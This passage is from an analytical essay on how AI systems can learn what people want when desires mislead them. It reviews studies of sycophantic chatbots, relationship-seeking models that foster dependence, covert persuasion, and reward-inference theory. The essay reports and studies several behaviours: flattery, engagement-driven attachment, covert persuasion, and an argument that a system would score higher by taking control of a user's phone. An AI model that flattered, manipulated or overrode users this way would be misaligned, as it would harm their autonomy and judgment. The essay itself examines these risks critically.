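Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found signs that it does. They began with 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

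In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of such a post and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering version of the chatbot were more certain afterward that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. The effects in the first experiment were larger, about 2 points and 1.5 points.

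In both experiments, people rated the quality of the flattering advice 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They called the flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants called the critical one that, so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery and corrected for it. The ratings also aren't an independent check on the advice, because someone who has been convinced by a chatbot that she was right will naturally think its advice was good.

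These experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologized. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the other version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compared flattery with condemnation, and a balanced adviser might have produced results closer to the flatterer's on some measures. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. This objection applies less to the forum posts, because other people had already judged the writers to be at fault.

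The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports the same pattern after a single interaction, in three experiments with 2,405 people. It is good evidence that approval of personal advice can rise as the advice gets worse, but it doesn't show that this happens with questions such as how to fix a bicycle, where people can see whether the advice worked.

### Wanting more and liking less

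The most direct evidence that a chatbot can change what people want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less likely to seek a relationship with the user. The model joked, talked about its feelings and showed interest in the user at the warmest setting, and was formal and distant at the coldest. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

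People liked the relationship-seeking models more than the relationship-avoiding ones, but the difference shrank over time. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding models more engaging. They did not rate either kind significantly more helpful.

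Wanting showed the opposite pattern. Sadness when conversations ended, which the researchers used as a measure of attachment, was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew faster over the month. By the end, people who had used those versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The change seems to depend on repeated contact, because in a separate trial, where 1,506 people had a single conversation with one of the models, the model's warmth made no significant difference to their interest in AI companionship a month later.

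A desire for companionship could be well founded if the companionship did people good, but Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks with a relationship-seeking model made no discernible difference to people's emotional health, loneliness or social connections. Their mood improved a little after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

Across all versions of the model, 23% of participants came to want it more while liking it less, and 45% came to both want it and like it more. Some of the 23% used the colder versions, so relationship-seeking behavior doesn't account for the whole figure. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person came to want the model more while liking it less.

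Sadness at losing something is also a much less precise measure of wanting than a rat's return to an electrified rod. People are sad when a good holiday ends. The sadness in this trial rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The result resembles the separation that Robinson and Berridge describe, but it doesn't show that chatbots sensitize the brain as drugs do.

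For developers, when they ask people about their preferences may matter more than the psychology. A developer who asked people to compare the models after one conversation would find a clear preference for warmth, and would overestimate how engaging people would find it a month later. A developer who waited a month and asked whether people wanted more AI companionship would also get an answer in favor of warmth, but by then the models would have helped to produce that answer. Ratings of helpfulness stayed stable and favored neither kind of model.

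### Covert and open persuasion

Four weeks of friendly conversation may change what people want. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot changes people's views when it is instructed to persuade them. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

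Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When people had to choose for or against the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The larger effect fits with the finding by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

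The covert result is a good reason to doubt that chatbots can covertly change whatever people want. In Oddie's broad sense, a view about a policy is a desire, since someone who supports a tax cut prefers that it happen. But the experiment covered only one policy, and the chatbot could argue about it only when the subject came up. The experiment also didn't measure whether people came to want to use the chatbot more, or how highly they rated it.

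The chatbot also argued against what people already thought, which training on approval would do little to reward. Flattery reinforces what people already favor, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiment eight rounds of it were enough to make a difference. The relationship-seeking models didn't argue for anything, and users encountered their warmth in every conversation, not just when one subject came up. So the small effect of covert political argument doesn't rule out larger effects from flattery and companionship.

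Open persuasion changes minds far more, but the resulting desires aren't always worse evidence of value. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's persuasive advantage to how quickly it can supply a lot of information. If a woman gives to Save the Children because a chatbot told her accurately what the charity does, the conversation has made her desire to give better informed. If the chatbot made up the figures, learning this should undercut her desire as evidence that the gift will do good. The donation would be the same size in both cases, so an observer would have to read the conversation and check the figures to tell them apart.

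## How a learner can discount misleading desires

Nobody can investigate the origin of each of a million desires, so a learning program needs a general way to give misleading choices less weight. Suppose a company has 1,000 comparisons between option A, watching another hour of videos, and option B, going to sleep. People made half of them on impulse, late in the evening, and picked A 90% of the time. They made the other half on reflection, at midday, and picked A 30% of the time. If a program pools the comparisons, A wins 60% of them, and the Bradley–Terry formula with a β of 1 gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B's. If the program uses only the reflective choices, A's score is about 0.85 lower than B's.

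Assume for now that the reflective choices are right. Lowering β, which measures how consistently people pick the better option, is a sensible way to discount careless choices. It doesn't work for impulsive ones, because temptation pushes people in one direction rather than causing the random mistakes that β describes. If A is worse by 0.85, the formula predicts that people will choose A 30% of the time when β is 1 and 50% when β is 0. Lowering β therefore can't explain why they choose it 90% of the time.

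Letting the program estimate β for the impulsive choices would make things worse. Those choices split 90 to 10 and the reflective ones 70 to 30, so the impulsive ones look more consistent. The program would fit the data best by giving the impulsive choices a very high β. It would then infer that people choose most carefully late at night and that A is very slightly better.

The formula needs another term for the push:

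P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βΔr + b)))

Here Δr is A's score minus B's, and b is a bias towards A unrelated to how good A is. If β is 1 and Δr is −0.85, the formula gives the observed 90% on impulse when b is 3.04, and the observed 30% on reflection when b is 0.

With this bias, an impulsive pick of A is weak evidence that A is better. People would pick A 98% of the time if it were better by 0.85 and 90% of the time if it were worse by 0.85, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.09. Putting the phone down despite the temptation is much stronger evidence. People would do that 10% of the time if sleep were better and 2% of the time if it were worse, a ratio of 5 in favor of sleep. A good correction would therefore keep the impulsive choices but interpret them differently.

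The program can't find b from the impulsive choices alone. With β fixed at 1, those choices determine only the sum of Δr and b, which is 2.20. The videos might be better by 2.20 with no bias, or worse by 0.85 with a bias of 3.04, and more impulsive choices wouldn't help distinguish these cases. The reflective choices determine Δr only because they are assumed to be unbiased. If people at midday lean towards whatever sounds disciplined, so that b is −1 for those choices, then Δr is 0.15 and the videos are slightly better.

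A score can reflect things other than temptation. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, notes that if a model leaves out something that affected people's choices, the learned reward can include their beliefs and constraints. A commuter who never takes the train may dislike trains, or may not know that the station has reopened.

### Why behavior doesn't separate goals from biases

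Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns goals into behavior and includes all the person's biases. Even if an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that further observation can't help, any reward function is compatible with that behavior. This is because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the same behavior regardless of the reward function.

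Someone who turns on every radio within reach might want radios on and be good at getting what she wants, like Radiowoman. She might instead have no goals and turn on radios anyway, like Radioman. Or she might want radios off and always do the opposite of what would serve her goal. All three explanations predict the same behavior.

Some ambiguity in learned rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even an observer who knows the right choice model can recover a reward function only up to a term that depends on the person's situation, and adding such a term doesn't change the person's behavior. The ambiguity between goals and biases is more serious, because a machine that mistook a bias for a goal could fill Radioman's house with radios.

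When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. The three explanations of the radios add almost nothing to such a description, so they are among the simplest available. A realistic explanation would need much more detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate and wine, and a realistic explanation would have to specify the size of that effect for each.

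Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are more complex but don't prove it, partly because no one has precisely defined a realistic explanation. They do prove that an explanation is about as simple as its reverse, since changing the sign of both the goals and the planner takes only a few extra characters of code. A learner therefore can't use simplicity to choose between "she wants this and pursues it well" and "she wants the opposite and gets everything wrong".

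People infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call "normative assumptions". Their result shows that a machine needs these assumptions too and can't get them from observation alone, but it doesn't rule out machines learning what people want. Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because answering a question is also behavior. Someone still has to assume that people usually answer sincerely and know what they want.

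Knowing how a person reached a decision can help a learner work out what the person wants. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and bets against Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. She wants the money if she bet because her cards were probably better than his, but she wants to please him if she bet because his manner convinced her that he had the winning hand. The laser in the rat experiments was similar evidence, since it revealed a cause that the choice alone didn't show. But an observer who could observe Alice's thoughts would still have to know which were about cards and which were about Bob.

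Assumptions about biases can also be wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of how people choose almost always leads to a wrong reward function. It also reports a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues that, in some settings, even a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. The 2023 result describes a worst case. Assuming Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best behavior if people choose the best action most often, but in the videos example they don't.

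A bias can even be useful if the learner understands it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who can try for one of two prizes but might fall into a hole on the way. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever prize they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize they prefer, which shows the observer which one it is.

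### Modeling ignorance and temptation

One way to supply assumptions is to write down the likely biases and work out which combination of goals, beliefs and biases best explains what someone did. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and impatience. They modeled impatience by dividing the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, then changes their mind on day 30.

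In the paper's main example, a hungry person walks through a grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. Someone who doesn't foresee the temptation takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Someone who does foresee it takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A detour makes no sense for a person who just wants donuts, so it shows both that the person wants to eat at the cafe and that donuts would tempt them. Time limits that people set on their own phone use are similar evidence.

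Evans and colleagues gave their program three such walks, two of which ended at the donut shop. The program put the probability that the person preferred the cafe at 59%. A program that didn't allow for impatience inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the visit to the cafe as a random mistake.

They then showed the walks to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence of a majority. The survey also tests whether the program reasons like human observers, who could share its mistakes. The program can find only the biases that its designers thought of, and other explanations may fit the walks equally well. For example, the person may have been heading to a noodle shop on the longer route without knowing it was closed.

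Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply a similar idea to video feeds. They compare a feed to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and has to decide whether to refill it. In their model, a fast, impulsive process sometimes carries the user on to the next item. A slower, reflective process decides whether to stay only when the impulsive one isn't active. For the woman with the phone:

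videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Here q is the chance, after each video, that she would still get something out of another, and p is the chance that a video leads her to watch the next one regardless. Each video is worth v to her while she is interested, and W is what she would get from spending the time on something else. Both results are averages.

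Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. If q is 0.8 and videos have no pull, she watches 5 of them, for a net benefit of 5. If q is still 0.8 but p is also 0.8, she watches 4 more that do nothing for her, and her net benefit falls to 1. She would also watch 9 videos if they had no pull but were interesting enough to raise q to 8/9, and then her net benefit would be 9. The company sees sessions of 9 videos in both of the last two cases.

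If the company increases the pull further, her sessions grow until they average 10 videos and her net benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a platform changes only the pull, the setting that maximizes viewing leaves the user with no net benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several signals that could distinguish pull from interest. The company could ask users how satisfied they are after each session. If satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, the pull is keeping users there after their interest has faded. The company could also insert a break and see how many people leave, or turn on autoplay and see whether people watch much more celebrity gossip but only slightly more science. But designers can't interpret the results without some idea of how breaks and autoplay affect people, which "cannot be inferred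 from data alone". Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective process represents what the user really wants. They analyzed their model mathematically and didn't test it on users.

### Learning biases from examples

Designers may not know which biases matter. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that attributed the delay to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

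They tried to learn the planner from many tasks, assuming that people plan the same way in similar situations. That assumption isn't enough, because someone who always pursues a goal behaves the same as someone who always works against the opposite goal. So they also assumed either that people are fairly good at getting what they want, or that the program knows what people want in some of the tasks.

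They tested this on simulated people with biases such as impatience and overconfidence, who moved around small grid worlds. A program inferred each person's goals and then planned on that person's behalf. Programs that assumed perfect rationality earned 67% of the possible reward on average, and those that assumed Boltzmann rationality earned 80%. Programs that learned how people plan earned about 90% when they knew the goals in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, and about 85% when they started from the assumption that people are nearly rational. Without either the known goals or that assumption, they earned roughly nothing, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

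The learned planners were also imprecise. When the simulated people were perfectly rational, a program with an exact model of them earned 98%, while the programs that learned the planner earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, engineers would need to combine learning with what is already known about human biases.

Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer goals directly from behavior, without a planner, using examples where the goals are known. They report nearly perfect results on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues. The method can also handle behavior such as gestures, which communicate a goal without achieving it. But the network must be used on the same kind of behavior it was trained on, so one trained on midday choices might infer the wrong goals from late-night ones.

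Getting the labels is the hard part. A researcher who asks a volunteer to move a robot arm to a certain spot knows the volunteer's goal, but no one can assign a person the goal of having a good evening and then look up which evenings were good. Labels for desires like that would have to come from someone's judgment about what is valuable.

Most of these methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and studies how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning to act well. This approach would suit Lonnie's case, because his first choice of drink was much worse evidence of his needs than his later choices.

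### Ratings after the outcome

In Railton's account, a desire becomes more credible when the person has experienced its object. Engineers can use this by asking people about an outcome afterwards and comparing their answers with what they chose. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, propose such a method for films and videos. They assume that each item has some enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and some temptation:

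choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

The crucial assumption is that f is larger than c, meaning that enrichment matters more when people rate an item than when they choose it. A program can then estimate both quantities from two scores for each item.

The assumption has to be fairly precise, however. Suppose film A leads film B by 4 in people's choices and by 1 in their ratings, and c is 0.25. If ratings depend only on enrichment (f is 1), A is more enriching by 1. If f is 0.75, A is less enriching by 0.5, and its higher rating comes from temptation. Someone who knew only that ratings are more reliable than choices couldn't tell which film was more enriching.

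In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, users got more enrichment from recommendations based on this method than from those based on clicks or ratings alone. Anwar and colleagues also used real film ratings from MovieLens. The data didn't include clicks, so they simulated them, and they assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment. The results show that the method can work if its assumptions are true, but they don't show whether people's ratings are really less affected by temptation than their clicks.

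Knowing what is enriching isn't enough to decide what to recommend. One of the authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. A person who would otherwise be gambling online might benefit from a fairly tempting science program, because a worthier one wouldn't hold their attention. But a student who would otherwise be studying might benefit most from a recommendation that isn't tempting at all.

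A chatbot's developers could do something similar by asking people with back pain, a month later, whether the exercise plan helped and whether they would choose it again. But many people wouldn't answer, and those who gave up on the plan might be the least likely to. Later ratings also can't correct for harm that people don't connect with its cause, as with sugar. Nor can they correct for a system that has changed how people judge the outcome, for example by flattering them.

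### Reasons, endorsement and written standards

A rating shows how much someone approves of an outcome but not why. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a ranking of options mixes people's values with addictions, social pressure and passing fads. If someone puts work before family, the ranking looks the same whether they are ambitious or afraid of what coworkers would think. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent people's reasons as well.

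One existing method is moral graph elicitation, from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response, because people asked directly how ChatGPT should respond might answer with slogans from one side or the other. It records each person's answer on a "values card". The cards form a graph in which a link means that people judge one card wiser than another for a particular kind of situation.

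People's stated reasons give a learner information that it could never get from clicks. If someone says that they marked an answer down because it ignored the girl's fear, the developer can check other answers for the same fault. The method assumes that people can tell what influenced their judgment and can recognize a wiser value. Both assumptions seem reasonable for considerations that people have thought about, but someone who marks down a colleague's answer out of dislike may sincerely say that it was unclear.

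How people are asked about their preferences can also change their answers. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people's preferences depended on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People also liked a medical treatment better when researchers gave the chance of survival instead of the equivalent chance of death. Reflection may therefore create a new preference instead of revealing one that impulse had hidden. The new preference may still be better evidence if it takes more into account, but an interviewer who leads people towards a particular conclusion adds another bias.

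Developers can also train a system to follow a written standard. The standard could require a chatbot to favor what its users would endorse on reflection over what keeps them talking. Anthropic trains its models to follow a written constitution and OpenAI uses written policies, and both could include such a rule. The rule would apply even to users who have never rated anything. But somebody has to decide what a user would endorse, and a chatbot might just predict that users would endorse whatever its training had rewarded.

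Edelman and colleagues think written principles are too vague for this kind of work. They imagine a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot told to be helpful might give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. They want more structure, such as an account of how helpfulness relates to learning and honesty. They say their own approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. A standard of reflective endorsement would at least rule out some options, since a student who wants to become a nurse probably wouldn't endorse cheating in pharmacology.

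### Judging desires by other desires

Each of these methods relies on a judgment about value. Evans and colleagues treat the temptation of the donut shop as a bias, Kleinberg and colleagues side with the reflective process, and Anwar and colleagues trust ratings more than choices. This looks circular, because if desires are evidence about value, we shouldn't need to know what is valuable before deciding which desires to trust. Edelman and colleagues make the same objection to economists who correct preferences for mistakes, since the economists have to decide what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be without some further assumption.

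On Oddie's account, people can correct misleading desires by refining their desires against one another. They correct their perception of color similarly, learning to distrust red light because things that look alike in it look different in almost any other light. Chappell notes in discussing Oddie that people can tell by reflecting when their experience of color is likely to be unreliable, and that the same could be true of their experience of value.

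The woman with the phone can doubt her desire for another hour of videos without a theory of the good life. At midday she planned to go to bed early, the next morning she is sorry that she didn't, and she would advise a friend to sleep. Suppose each of these three is twice as likely if sleep is better for her than if the videos are, and her desire at eleven is 1.75 times as likely if the videos are better. If all four are independent and the starting odds are even, the odds that sleep is better are 8 to 1.75, a probability of about 82%.

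If the plan, the regret and the advice all come from a belief that watching videos is lazy, they count as only one piece of evidence, so the odds are 2 / 1.75 and the probability is about 53%.

Refinement can also make a bad set of desires more coherent. A man who despises outsiders might notice that he likes one of them, and resolve the conflict by ceasing to like that person. The women in southern India who didn't ask for clean water may have had no conflicting desire that would have alerted them to a problem. So a learner should also compare desires with facts about health and other outcomes.

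However, coherence alone cannot show that desires point towards what is good, because they would agree with one another just as well if they all pointed away from it. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of reversed goals again. A learner therefore has to start by assuming that people's desires are right more often than chance. Oddie gets this assumption from the principle that how things seem is some evidence of how they are, while Shah and colleagues assume that people are fairly good at pursuing their goals.

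The reasoning is therefore circular, but someone who trusts desires a little to begin with can still find out that some are much more reliable than others, just as people who trust their eyes can discover optical illusions. No method of correction will help someone who starts with no trust in desires at all to learn from them. The practical danger is that engineers will build in a much stronger assumption, such as that reflection is always right, and present the result as something they learned from the data.

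### The risk of paternalism

A system that can tell when people's desires mislead them may have a reason to overrule them. Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the "darker side" of that argument, which is that a robot that best served such a person's preferences would take control away from them.

Suppose that, left to herself, the woman has an evening worth 6 points. A system that controlled her phone could give her one worth 10 if it were right about what she wants, and 0 if it were wrong. The system would score higher by taking over unless it was wrong more than 40% of the time, so uncertainty about what she wants protects her only if it is large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics contains no concept of self-determination.

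One reply is that a system can give a desire less weight as evidence without overriding it. A friend who thinks the woman would be better off asleep can say so, or offer to remind her at ten tomorrow. Developers could add points to the system's score when she makes her own decisions, but a large enough gain elsewhere would still outweigh them. On Mill's view, her right to decide should instead limit what the system may do to raise its score.

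Another reply is that leaving desires uncorrected isn't neutral. A feed has to show something next, and one that follows clicks gives the woman what she wants at eleven over what she wants at midday. If she sets a time limit and the app enforces it, the correction is her own, as it was for most participants in the phone experiment who could set limits. Self-correction works less well for people who have lost interest in something they never had a chance to try, or who, like Bob, are happy with how a system has changed them.

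Reflection can also be a poor guide to what people want. Many people would probably tell an interviewer that they ought to watch more documentaries. A system that always believed them would fill their screens with documentaries, and they would be right to resent this after a hard day at work. The safest corrections are therefore ones that people can see and undo. If a user turns a correction off and is still glad they did a month later, that is evidence that the learner was wrong.

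The errors call for different corrections, and a learner first needs a signal that shows which one it is dealing with:

| Source of error | Signal | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The same person answers differently when asked again | Lower β |
| Impulse | Plans and time limits go against choices made in the moment | Add a bias term for those choices |
| Wanting without liking | People keep choosing something but rate it poorly afterwards | Give later ratings more weight than choices |
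| False belief | A record of what the person saw or knew | Credit the choice to what they thought they were getting |
| Lack of options | Interest rises once an option becomes available | Treat earlier lack of interest as weak evidence, and offer the option |
| Malice | The people affected object | Count the desire only as evidence of what would please the person |
| Influence by the system | Approval rises with exposure while independent checks don't improve | Use judgments from people the system hasn't influenced |
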